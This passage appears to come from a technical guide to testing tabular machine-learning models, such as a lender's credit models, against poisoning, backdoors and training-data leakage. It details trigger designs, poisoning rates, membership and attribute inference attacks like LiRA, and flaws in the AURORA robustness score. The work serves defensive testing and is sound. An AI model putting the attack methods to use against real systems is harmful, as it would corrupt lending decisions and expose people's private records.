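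Which labels an attacker flips matters as well as how many. According to *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), an attacker who uses the model's gradients to choose the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable by flipping only 5% of them.

### Backdoors made from column values

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that changes a trained model's predictions only for rows with a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker writes the trigger into some training rows and gives them the desired label.

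A trigger in a table has to consist of column values, unlike one in an image, which can be a small patch in a corner. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tabdoor, an attack that ranks the columns by their importance to several ordinary models and then sets one to three of them to fixed values. The paper compares two kinds of trigger. An out-of-bounds trigger exceeds a column's largest value by 10% of the column's range, so if ages run from 20 to 80, the trigger is an age of 86. An in-bounds trigger gives three important columns their most common values, in a combination that no clean row contains.

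Poisoning 3% of the rows with an out-of-bounds trigger value in a single column brought the attack success rate close to 100% in all but one case, regardless of the column, but a simple range check would catch these rows. In-bounds triggers are harder to spot and needed poisoning rates of up to 3%. Both kinds of trigger also worked on XGBoost in most tests. In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the trigger only to rows that already have the target label. Against the TabNet network on forest cover data, this took 121 poisoned rows, compared with 37 when the attacker could change labels.

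Categorical columns are more difficult because a method based on gradients can't move a category by a small amount. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, replace each category with a number based on its frequency:

$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

Here $c$ is the number of rows with that category and $c_{\max}$ is the number with the most common category. With 700 employed, 200 self-employed and 100 unemployed applicants, the codes are 0, 0.72 and 0.86. The attack then learns one shift for each column that pushes rows towards the target class, and rounds each result to the nearest valid code. A shift of 0.5 turns "employed" into "self-employed" and "self-employed" into "unemployed". Because the same shift can produce different categories in different rows, a defender can't search the data for one fixed combination.

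The table shows attack success rates with 2% of the rows poisoned. BadNets is an older image attack that Tajalli and colleagues adapted by setting about 8% of the columns to random valid values.

| Data | Attack | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income | BadNets | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| Adult income | Tabdoor | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
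| Adult income | CatBack | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bank marketing | BadNets | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Bank marketing | Tabdoor | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| Bank marketing | CatBack | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

CatBack was clearly stronger against the three neural networks, but BadNets did slightly better against XGBoost, the model a lender is most likely to use. On three larger datasets, nearly all combinations of attack and model exceeded a 95% success rate. This may be due more to the number of poisoned rows than to the data, since poisoning 2% of the rows means about 220 rows in the bank data and 220,000 in the largest dataset.

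Some of CatBack's success may come from evasion rather than poisoning. The attack optimises its shift on a clean model until that model predicts the target class, so the shift is itself an evasion attack. The main results list success rates only for poisoned models. Pleiter and colleagues acknowledge the same problem on one dataset, where their in-bounds trigger already made the clean model predict the target class in most cases. A tester should therefore apply the trigger to the clean model too and report both success rates.

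The applicant may not be able to use such a trigger. Both attacks choose columns for their effect on the model, without a mutability mask to exclude features she can't change, such as her age.

Defences from image research give mixed results. Spectral Signatures compares a neural network's internal activations across the training rows and looks for a distinct group. It separated most of Tabdoor's poisoned rows from the clean ones, but largely failed once the attackers used the most common values within the target class. The CatBack attack evaded it in more than 78% of cases. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean rows rarely activate and then retrains the network. In one Tabdoor test, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and lowered accuracy by about three points, but it failed to stop CatBack in more than 75% of cases. Both defences rely on the internal layers of a neural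 network, so they can't be applied directly to tree ensembles.

### Triggers for numerical outputs

A regression model can have a backdoor too, and the four-point example needs only a small change to show it. Give the three clean rows a second column, $z$, that is always 0, and add one poisoned row with $x = 0$, $z = 1$ and an output of −3. Least squares now fits

$$f(x, z) = x - 3z$$

The slope for $x$ is still 1, and all four rows fit perfectly. But the prediction for any future row with $z = 1$ is 3 lower. For the lender, $z$ might be a promotional code that no earlier customer used. The poisoned row has a leverage of 1, the highest possible, and no error, so a defence that removes badly fitting rows would not remove it.

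*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) develops a general form of backdoor attack that poisons a single training row. The attacker must know the training method, the number of training rows, and limits on the inputs and outputs. The proof for regression also assumes that the attacker can query the poisoned model, but in experiments an attacker without queries did about as well.

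The tester has to define success, as in an evasion test on a regression model. Suppose the trigger lowers every predicted loss by €1,000, so that €1,650 becomes €650 and €2,700 becomes €1,700. Both changes count as successes if the goal is a fall of at least €900, but only the first does if the goal is an output within €100 of €650. A trigger column in a linear model always adds the same amount, so it can't send every applicant to the same value, but a neural network or a tree ensemble can learn to do that.

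Researchers have built backdoors that target single values and others that target whole patterns. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021) reports a 96% attack success rate and a mean squared error of 0.030 on clean data. The attack added 4,000 poisoned rows and 12,000 correct rows, and the correct rows keep the backdoor from spreading to nearby inputs. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes backdoors in forecasting models, where a trigger in the past readings produces a preset curve at chosen positions in the forecast.

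Backdoors are harder to detect in regression models than in classifiers. Some classifier defences test each class in turn, looking for a suspiciously small change to the inputs that makes the model assign every row to that class. A regression model outputs a number, so there is no list of classes to test. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which deals with image models, gives this as one reason why classifier defences fail on regression.

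### Measures, rates and access

Poisoning tests produce several kinds of result:

| What the test measures | Classifier | Regression model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General damage | Fall in accuracy or PR-AUC on clean rows | Rise in RMSE on clean rows |
| Backdoor success | Share of triggered rows that reach the target class | Share of triggered rows that reach a target value or move by a set amount |
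| Side effects of a backdoor | Change in accuracy or PR-AUC on clean rows | Change in RMSE on clean rows |

A rise in error has no fixed limit, whereas accuracy can fall by at most 100 percentage points. A relative rise can mislead, as it does in evasion tests. In the four-point example, the clean error is zero, so every added row in the table produces an infinite relative rise. The absolute rise in RMSE on the clean rows is more informative. It is 0.75 for (0, −3) and 1.31 for (3, −3).

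A backdoor test should report both the success rate on triggered rows and the model's performance on clean rows, since a model that gives every row the target label has a success rate of 100%. Accuracy can be a poor measure of performance on clean rows. In CatBack's card-fraud data, only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that never reports fraud is 99.8% accurate. The poisoned models' accuracy of about 99.9% is therefore weak evidence that they still detect fraud, and PR-AUC would be a better check.

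The report should give the number of poisoned rows and the denominator along with any poisoning rate. If an attacker adds 100 rows to 400 clean ones, the rate is 20% of the final training set or 25% of the original one. Pleiter and colleagues give their clean-label rates as a share of the target class, so the attack on forest cover data appears to need a rate of 2% instead of 0.01%, which is 200 times as high, although the number of poisoned rows only rises from 37 to 121. The report should also state whether the attacker added rows or altered existing ones, because altering a row removes a genuine one. For the lender, a sensible upper limit on the poisoning rate is the share of closed loans that one broker supplies.

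Testers should define the attacker's access just as carefully, because "black-box" has no consistent meaning in this research. Jagielski and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but doesn't have the training data, while Tajalli and colleagues use it for one who has all the training data but doesn't know the model. A tester should instead list what the attacker can read (training rows, columns, algorithm, trained weights) and write (inputs, labels or both, and within what limits). The report should also state whether the lender's usual data checks ran before training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a CatBack attack with "fraud" as its target would add about 2,800 fraud labels to a dataset with fewer than 600 real frauds, and simply counting the labels would expose it.

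## Tests for leakage of training records

The potential victims of membership and attribute inference are the people whose records the lender used for training. These attacks do not change the lender's model or its decisions.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analyses attacks that treat a low loss, meaning a small prediction error, as a sign that a record was in the training data. The simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold. The applicant's earlier loan, which the probability model gives a 0.98 chance of repayment, has a loss of 0.02, compared with about 0.16 for similar repaid loans outside the training data.

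However, losses differ for reasons unrelated to training. A wealthy customer with a tiny loan might get 0.99 whether or not the lender trained on her record, and the threshold flags her as a member either way. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the threshold attack on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could confidently identify non-members but not members.

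Shadow models help to separate the two causes of a low loss. The attacker trains models of the same type on similar data and, knowing which rows went into each, can observe how training on a record changes the output. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the idea and trained a further model to recognise the difference. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues instead measures the difference separately for each record:

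1. Draw many random training sets from similar data, half with the record and half without it.
2. Train a shadow model on each.
3. Note the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's true outcome, and convert it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is closer to a normal distribution.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the rest.
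5. Query the target model and calculate how much more likely its score is under the first distribution than under the second.

Suppose the scores for the applicant's old loan average 2.94 (a probability of 0.95) with the record and 1.73 (0.85) without it, and both have a standard deviation of 0.8. The target's probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89, which is about 19 times as likely if the loan was in the training data. For the wealthy customer, the two distributions nearly coincide, so the ratio is close to 1 and the attack is inconclusive.

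Carlini and colleagues used 64 to 256 shadow models per dataset. Each record is in half of the training sets, so the same models can be used to test every record. An offline version, which needs less compute, uses only shadow models trained without the target records and checks whether the real model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full version.

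### Residuals and hard-to-predict records

The loss model returns no class probabilities, so the equivalent signal is the residual, the amount the lender actually lost minus the predicted amount. Yeom and colleagues use the squared residual as the loss function for continuous outputs.

A fixed threshold on residuals is a poor test of whether a record was in a regression model's training data. Suppose residuals are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of €300 on training loans and €400 on other loans. The best single threshold flags loans with residuals within about €344 of zero, which includes 75% of training loans but also 61% of the others. A stricter threshold hardly helps. Even a residual of zero is only 400/300 = 1.33 times as likely for a training loan, so if there are equal numbers of both, at most 57% of the flagged loans are training loans.

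The tester therefore has to calibrate the residual for each record, for example by using shadow models as in LiRA. The next table shows two invented loans:

| | Small loan, fully repaid | Large loan, defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual loss | €0 | €9,000 |
| Average prediction, shadow models without the loan | €15 | €2,700 |
| Average prediction, shadow models with the loan | €15 | €5,500 |
| Target model's prediction | €15 | €5,200 |
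| Residual | −€15 | €3,800 |
| Fixed threshold of €344 | Member | Non-member |
| Calibrated attack | No conclusion | Member |

The fixed threshold flags the small loan only because it is easy to predict. It misses the large one, although the model's prediction is far higher than a model trained without that loan would give. If the predictions in the second row have a standard deviation of about €400, the model's €5,200 is more than six standard deviations above their average.

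In ordinary linear regression, an exact formula shows how much a record affects its own residual:

$$\text{residual with the record} = (1-h_i) \times \text{residual without it}$$

Here $h_i$ is the record's leverage, which was 0.83 for the row (3, −3) in the four-point poisoning example. Average leverage equals the number of parameters divided by the number of rows. A loss model with nine parameters and 10,000 loans has an average leverage of 0.0009, so training on a typical loan shrinks that loan's residual by less than 0.1%. An attacker has almost no chance of detecting such a small change.

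The risk of leaking training records grows as the number of parameters approaches the number of rows. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves, for linear regression on normally distributed data, that adding parameters to a model that already has more than it needs to fit every row makes membership inference easier. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights and is often used to reduce overfitting, also makes the attack easier in this setting.

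Comparing a model's errors on test and training data is a useful first check because it takes little compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between the ratio of the two losses and LiRA's success. With the standard deviations above, the ratio of mean squared errors is 1.78. But the ratio compares averages, so it could be close to 1 even if a few records, like the large loan, were easy to identify.

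### Thresholds from quantile regression

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, calibrate the threshold without shadow models. Their attack needs one additional model and no knowledge of the target's design:

1. Choose a false-positive rate $\alpha$, such as 1%.
2. Query the target on records that were not in its training data, and note its score for each.
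3. Train a model that predicts, from a record's columns, the score that only 1% of similar non-members exceed.
4. Flag a record as a member if its score reaches that prediction.

The third step minimises the pinball loss. For a predicted threshold $q$ and an actual score $s$, it is

$$\max\{\alpha(q-s),\ (1-\alpha)(s-q)\}$$

At $\alpha = 1\%$, a threshold one unit too low adds 0.99 to the loss, while one that is one unit too high adds 0.01. Training therefore raises the threshold until only about 1% of non-members score above it. Bertran and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is exactly $\alpha$ under mild conditions, but the proof assumes the best fit to the whole population, which training on a finite sample only approximates.

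The quantile attack was tested on CatBoost classifiers and compared with LiRA, which used 64 shadow models. On four public tabular datasets, at a false-positive rate of 1%, 83% to 88% of the records flagged by the quantile attack were in the training data, compared with 80% to 90% for LiRA. On four tasks from US census data, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the figures were 56% to 85% for the quantile attack and 50% to 69% for LiRA. Guessing would give 50%. Small differences between the attacks probably mean little, because on one census task LiRA's figure fell from 73% to 65% when the number of shadow models rose from 16 to 64, although more models should help.

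The paper's definitions allow numerical outcomes, but its experiments cover only classifiers. For the loss model, the tester could predict the residual size below which only 1% of similar non-members fall. This would work for the small loan but miss the large one, because its residual of €3,800 is high compared with those of similar loans. LiRA detects the large loan by comparing its residuals in models trained with and without it.

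### What an average can hide

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members flagged | 620 | 30 |
| Members missed | 380 | 970 |
| Non-members flagged | 500 | 1 |
| Non-members cleared | 500 | 999 |
| True-positive rate | 62% | 3% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 51.5% |
| Membership advantage | 0.12 | 0.029 |
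| Precision | 55% | 97% |

Yeom and colleagues define membership advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Attack B exposes 30 people almost with certainty, while attack A's flags are little better than guesses. Yet A scores higher on both membership advantage and accuracy, and B scores close to chance. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, can hide the same problem because it averages over all thresholds.

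Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. On one set of images, LiRA had a true-positive rate of 8.4% at that false-positive rate and the simple threshold had 0.0%, although their accuracies differed by only about four percentage points.

Precision also depends on how many people the attacker checks. If attacker B checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, the attack flags the same 30 members and about 99 non-members. Precision falls to 23%, while the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

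Testing an attack at a low false-positive rate requires a lot of data, because with fewer than 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% doesn't allow even one false positive. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, faced this limit when they attacked decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models on six datasets, most of them medical. One dataset had only 583 patients, who had to be split between training, testing and the attack. They ran LiRA with 100 shadow models on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings. The number of members found was statistically significant in only 451 cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, and in 97 cases at 0.1%. Random guessing could produce up to about 3,700 significant results in that many tests at the 5% level, so these counts are weak evidence that LiRA can confidently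 identify individuals in such models.

Another of their metrics was almost always significant. It is the share of members among the 1% of records that the attack ranks as most likely to be members, minus the share among the 1% it ranks as least likely. A significant result shows some leakage, but not necessarily the kind that exposes members. The threshold attack on images would score 0.48, because 48% of its top-ranked records and none of its bottom-ranked ones were members.

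### Forecasts, synthetic tables and foundation models

For forecasting models, *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) adapts LiRA and a related attack to errors on time series. It tests separately whether a single record was in the training data and whether any of a user's records were. The second test matters for data such as meter readings, where one household supplies many records and weak signals from each can add up.

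*MIA-EPT* (2025) uses prediction errors to attack synthetic tables, which organisations sometimes publish in place of real data. The attacker trains models on the synthetic table to predict each column from the others, then applies them to a real person's record. The errors help show whether the table's generator was trained on that record.

Tabular foundation models can leak information about both the labelled examples they read with each query and the data they were originally trained on. *TabPATE* (2026) finds that membership among the labelled examples leaks even when the model returns only labels instead of probabilities, and that the leak gets worse if the attacker can add examples. For the original training data, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that standard membership signals are weak, but that combining many specialised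 signals can reveal whether a whole dataset was used. This worked almost perfectly on SAP-RPT-1-OSS, which was trained on real tables, but models trained on synthetic tables were largely resistant.

### Warfarin doses and genetic markers

In the best-known attribute inference study, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained a linear regression model on 2,644 patients to predict the right dose of warfarin from age, height, weight, other medication and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The attacker tries to find a patient's genotype, knowing the patient's actual dose, some or all of the non-genetic columns, how common each value is, and the model's typical error.

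The attack lists every row consistent with what the attacker knows and runs each through the model. It then chooses the genotype $v$ with the largest total weight:

$$\arg\max_v \sum_{x:\ x_t = v} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

where $x_t$ is the genotype column, $\pi(y, f(x))$ is how likely the known dose $y$ is when the model predicts $f(x)$, and $p_i(x_i)$ is how common each value is. Take an invented patient on 25 mg a week whose other columns are all known, and a model with a typical error of 10 mg:

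| VKORC1 variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Probability given the dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G/G | 35% | 44 mg | 10% |
| A/G | 36% | 34 mg | 41% |
| A/A | 29% | 24 mg | 49% |

Without the model, the attacker's best guess would be A/G. With the model, it is A/A.

In the study, the attack guessed the VKORC1 variant correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for a baseline that always guessed the most common variant. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than this baseline, which was right for 75% of patients. A model trained directly to predict the CYP2C9 variant did no better, so the dosing model probably contained little information about it.

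Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defence. Its strength depends on a privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, with smaller values meaning more noise. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the perturbation budget. At $\varepsilon \le 1$, the attack no longer worked better on training patients than on others. But in simulated clinical trials, models with $\varepsilon \le 5$ raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes by a factor of up to 1.26 compared with the usual fixed starting dose.

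Yeom and colleagues prove that differential privacy with a budget of $\varepsilon$ limits membership advantage to $e^\varepsilon - 1$. This bound is 0.105 for a budget of 0.1. For a budget of 1 it is 1.72, which guarantees nothing because the advantage can't exceed 1. The protection that Fredrikson and colleagues measured at that budget was therefore better than the bound guarantees.

### Members, non-members and an imputer

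Whether the warfarin result is a leak is debatable. VKORC1 affects how much warfarin people need, so a patient's dose is evidence about the gene even if the patient never took part in the study. The attack's accuracy on VKORC1 was only about 3 percentage points higher for patients in the training set than for the 853 in the validation set. The difference persisted across 100 other splits of the data, so it is probably real, but it accounts for a small part of the 22-point gain over guessing.

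A tester can separate these effects by running the attack on members and non-members and comparing both with an imputer, a model that fills in the missing column without access to the target. For employment status, the lender might get these results:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always guess "employed" | 70% |
| Imputer without the loan model | 74% |
| Attack on non-members | 80% |
| Attack on members | 83% |

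The 3 points between the last two rows are the extra risk to people whose records the lender used. The 6 points between the imputer and the attack on non-members come from general patterns that the model reveals to this attacker, and they affect everyone. The attacker could have reached 74% without the model.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the privacy risk of attribute inference. Yeom and colleagues count only how much better an attack works on people in the training data than on the general population, because comparing the attack with imputation done without the model doesn't isolate the risk to people in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measure how much better an attack works with the model than without it. They argue that a person whose sensitive value becomes easier to guess is harmed whether or not their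 record was in the training data, and that differential privacy doesn't prevent this because it protects individual records, not general patterns.

Their experiments show why the imputer matters. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three of the attribute inference attacks they tested. They also looked for Hispanic patients in Texas hospital data and counted how many of each method's 100 most confident guesses were right. The result depended on how many similar records the attacker already had:

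| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imputer | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the differences are within the margin of error, so the model adds almost nothing. But with 50, the white-box attack, which reads the neurons most closely linked to the sensitive value, is right about twice as often as the imputer. A tester who gives the imputer far more data than a real attacker would have could therefore wrongly conclude that the model leaks nothing.

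### Releasing a model from a secure environment

Hospitals and statistics offices often let researchers analyse confidential records only inside a trusted research environment, where staff check every result before it leaves. Staff can inspect a table for cells that describe too few people, but most trained models are too complex to check by hand, according to *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021). *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, an open-source Python package for checking models before release.

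One part of SACRO-ML wraps common classifiers, including decision trees and random forests, and warns researchers about risky settings before training. For example, scikit-learn's trees by default allow a leaf that contains a single person. The environment's staff set the acceptable limits in a file that researchers can't edit. The other part runs three attacks on the trained model:

- **LiRA** estimates what a strong attacker could achieve.
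- **Worst-case membership inference** trains an attack model on the target's outputs for the real training and test rows. No outsider would have this information, so the result is meant to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.
- **Worst-case attribute inference** removes one value from a record, tries every possible replacement and guesses the one that gives the highest confidence. If there is no clear winner above a set threshold, it answers "don't know". For a numerical column, a guess counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value.

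For each column, SACRO-ML reports an attribute risk ratio, which is the share of training records with a correct guess divided by the share of test records with a correct guess. Shares of 12% and 8% give a ratio of 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. The ratio controls for general patterns but doesn't show how large the shares are. Shares of 0.2% and 0.1% give a ratio of 2, while 60% and 58% give only 1.03, so a checker should look at the shares as well.

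When a researcher asks to release a model, SACRO-ML generates a report for the staff, who decide whether to release it. They can consider that some columns are more sensitive than others, and can ask the researcher to retrain the model with safer settings.

Preen and Smith propose two checks to run before the attacks, both of which take less computation. The first uses only the model's settings. They learned simple rules from one dataset, and on the other five the rules identified the riskiest fifth of settings with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the type of model. Calling every setting safe would be 80% accurate. One rule marks an XGBoost model as high-risk if it has more than 12 trees, a depth of at least 4 and a minimum child weight of 3 or less, which includes XGBoost's defaults. Avoiding risky settings often reduces the model's performance only slightly. For random forests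 on one dataset, it lowered the attack's highest AUC by 0.13 and the model's own AUC by 0.005.

The second check examines the trained model for warning signs that statisticians already look for in tables, such as groups with too few people or predictions that are completely certain. Nearly all models with the full set of warning signs also showed some leakage under LiRA, but so did many models with none of them. The checks can therefore justify rejecting a model, but not approving one.

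Smith and colleagues, who are promoting their own package, doubt that any of three other open-source tools (ML Privacy Meter, TensorFlow Privacy and ART) meets the needs of research environments. They object that most such tools work only with particular kinds of model and require expertise to run and interpret. They also criticise the field's focus on average risk, a criticism that is not entirely fair to TensorFlow Privacy, since Carlini and colleagues published LiRA's code in its repository. They say none of the three tools combines attacks with checks before training and a standard report for release staff.

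SACRO-ML, like ART, appears to have been maintained recently. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) cites an August 2025 revision of the SACRO-ML paper. Smith and colleagues cite 2024 versions of ML Privacy Meter and TensorFlow Privacy. The lender could use SACRO-ML for its probability model, but the attacks as described rely on class probabilities, which the loss model doesn't return. ART's learned membership attack accepts the loss model's errors, but the testers would have to train the shadow models themselves to calibrate those errors for each loan.

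## How attack results become one robustness score

The tests described so far would leave the lender with dozens of separate rates, but a manager who has to approve a model may want a single number. AURORA, the tool by Silva and colleagues, calculates one for evasion attacks on tabular classifiers. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is divided into five bands of about 20 points each: not robust, weakly robust, moderately robust, robust and very robust.

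### From altered rows to a score

AURORA runs each attack in two forms. The untargeted form tries to change the prediction to any other class, and the targeted form tries to reach one chosen class. The tool then calculates three percentages:

- The attack success rate is the share of rows that a targeted attack moves into the chosen class.
- The misclassification rate is the share of rows whose prediction changes.
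- Attack deterioration is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

The score is 100 minus the average of deterioration, misclassification rate and targeted success. The first two largely measure the same thing. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025), a dissertation on an earlier version of AURORA, notes that deterioration equals the misclassification rate if the model's clean accuracy is 100%. For an accurate model, changed predictions therefore get about twice the weight of targeted success.

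Before averaging, AURORA discounts the first two percentages if the altered rows are too far from the originals. The permitted distance is

$$T = 2C + \sum_j |\text{median}(X_j)|$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the numerical ones. The first term allows every categorical feature to switch once, at a distance of 2 each. The second is harder to justify, because the median of a scaled column is often close to zero however much the column varies.

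If the median is zero for all seven of the lender's numerical columns and there is one categorical feature, $T$ is 2. An attack that changes the applicant's employment status uses the whole allowance, but one that leaves it alone can add two standard deviations, or €32,000, to her income without any discount.

If a row is further away than $T$, AURORA adds a penalty for each invalid value, such as a fraction in a one-hot column. The penalty is a tenth of $T$ times the number of categorical features. With $x$ as the distance beyond $T$, the percentage is then multiplied by

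$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & 0 < x \le T \\ \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & x > T \end{cases}$$

The weight falls to 0.1 at twice the permitted distance and then approaches zero. Read literally, the rule does not penalize an invalid row within $T$. For example, the impossible employment status (0.7, 0.3, 0) differs from (1, 0, 0) in two positions, so its distance is 2 and it would count in full.

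The published results show one median-based distance and one weight per attack. If slightly more than half of the successful rows have large distances, the attack loses nearly all its credit, even for its feasible rows. If slightly fewer than half do, all the successful rows count in full, including the impossible ones.

### The intrusion detector

Silva and colleagues tested a CatBoost model that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of three kinds of attack. It uses two numerical features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). Its clean accuracy on the 1,000 test rows was 99.3%. The goal of the targeted attacks was to make the model classify the 737 malicious rows as harmless.

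The table gives the results that enter the score when the attacks respect AURORA's encoding rules. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Targeted success, adjusted | Untargeted misclassification, adjusted | Deterioration, untargeted | Deterioration, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2PM | 84.53 | 89.20 | 88.62 | 72.00 |
| HopSkipJump | 48.30 | 42.90 | 42.30 | 40.79 |
| Boundary Attack | 12.21 | 10.20 | 9.26 | 10.78 |
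| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The Boundary Attack's adjusted misclassification rate should not exceed its unadjusted rate of 9.4%, so 10.20 is probably an error. It changes the score by less than 0.1.)

For the worst case, AURORA takes the highest figure for each of the three measures. All three come from A2PM:

$$100 - \frac{84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62}{3} = 12.55$$

This is the published score of 13, or "not robust". The 84.53% success rate means that A2PM disguised 623 of the 737 malicious rows as harmless, which is more informative for a security team than the score.

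The same model scores 65, or "robust", when AURORA averages over all the attacks. Silva and colleagues describe the average as a general assessment under typical conditions and recommend the worst case for high-risk uses. But an attacker who tries several methods will keep the one that works, so the average only describes an attacker who uses a single method chosen at random.

### What a failed attack adds

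ZOO changed no predictions, most likely because its small steps don't reach the model's split points. Its result still counts for a quarter of the average. The next table shows the score with and without ZOO. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published table and do not appear in the study.

| Attacks included | Targeted success | Misclassification | Deterioration | Score | Rating |
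| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all four | 36.26 | 35.58 | 32.97 | 65.1 | Robust |
| Average without ZOO | 48.35 | 47.43 | 43.96 | 53.4 | Moderately robust |
| Worst case | 84.53 | 89.20 | 88.62 | 12.6 | Not robust |
| Worst case without A2PM | 48.30 | 42.90 | 42.30 | 55.5 | Moderately robust |

Removing an attack that had no effect lowers the score by almost 12 points and changes the rating. These averages use targeted runs for the first measure, untargeted runs for the second and both for the third, which reproduces the published score of 65. Averaging misclassification over both kinds of run instead lowers the score from about 66 to about 54 and changes the rating in the same way.

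Conversely, if the tool included four more attacks as ineffective as ZOO, the average score would rise to 83 and the model would be rated "very robust". Silva and colleagues reasonably left out the Carlini & Wagner attack because it can't run on CatBoost. But ZOO also failed to get any useful information from the model, and its zeros still counted as evidence of robustness.

The worst-case score also depends on which attacks are run, though adding an attack can never raise it. A lender that ran only the better-known attacks, without A2PM, would have got a score of 55.5 instead of 12.6. Two of AURORA's authors helped develop A2PM, and it was the only attack with settings chosen for this dataset. The others kept their defaults apart from the encoding rules.

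### Why unsuitable attacks produce a high score

Silva and colleagues then ran HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and ZOO in their original form, without the encoding rules. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions, but its rows had a distance of 147.22 when the permitted distance was 4.03. That gives a weight of 0.0014 and an adjusted misclassification rate of 0.12%. The highest adjusted success rate was 0.14%, so the worst-case score is

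$$100 - \frac{0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07}{3} = 72.9$$

The published figure is 73, and the average over the three attacks is 83. The model therefore counts as "robust" or "very robust" under unsuitable attacks, even though it scored 13 and 65 under suitable ones.

The 81.07 in the formula is deterioration, which AURORA never discounts. Silva and colleagues explain that deterioration combines clean and attacked accuracy, so a discount would mix up the two. An attack that produces only far-fetched rows therefore can't push the score below about 67, even if it changes every prediction. If AURORA discounted deterioration as well, the worst-case score would be almost 100.

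Without the penalty, impossible rows would count the same as realistic ones, and the model would look vulnerable to attacks that nobody could carry out. According to Silva's dissertation, a row very far from the original may also represent a different case, for which a different prediction could be correct. The designers also wanted the penalty to grow gradually and never erase a result completely.

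But an infeasible row is not evidence that the model would withstand a feasible one. AURORA's formula counts such a row almost as a failed attack, and FraudBench's filter makes models look safe in a similar way. Silva and colleagues warn that the score of 83 is not an absolute evaluation and that it shows how a user can misjudge a model by testing it wrongly. A safer design would give no score when nearly all the successful rows are infeasible, and would prompt the user to choose other attacks.

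The discount can also fail in the opposite direction. In the dissertation's case study, Silva tested a CatBoost model on unscaled data, and one column with very large values raised the permitted distance to 1,277,308. HopSkipJump's invalid rows had a distance of only 802, so its 76% misclassification rate counted in full. A2PM changed a single prediction with a valid row, and only that result received a discount.

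This affected the comparison between models. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 48 and a neural network tested on scaled data scored 61, so the neural network looked more robust. Applied only to the runs that respected the encoding rules, the same formula gives 94 for CatBoost and 90 for the network. The published 13-point gap came from invalid rows, and with just 100 test rows, a 4-point gap means little. Silva acknowledges that the permitted distance was a key factor in these scores.

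A row can pass AURORA's checks and still be impossible. The checks cover the encoding of each feature separately, so they would accept UDP traffic with a "reset" state, which exists only in TCP. They also can't show whether altered attack traffic would still do damage.

### Worst cases, row by row

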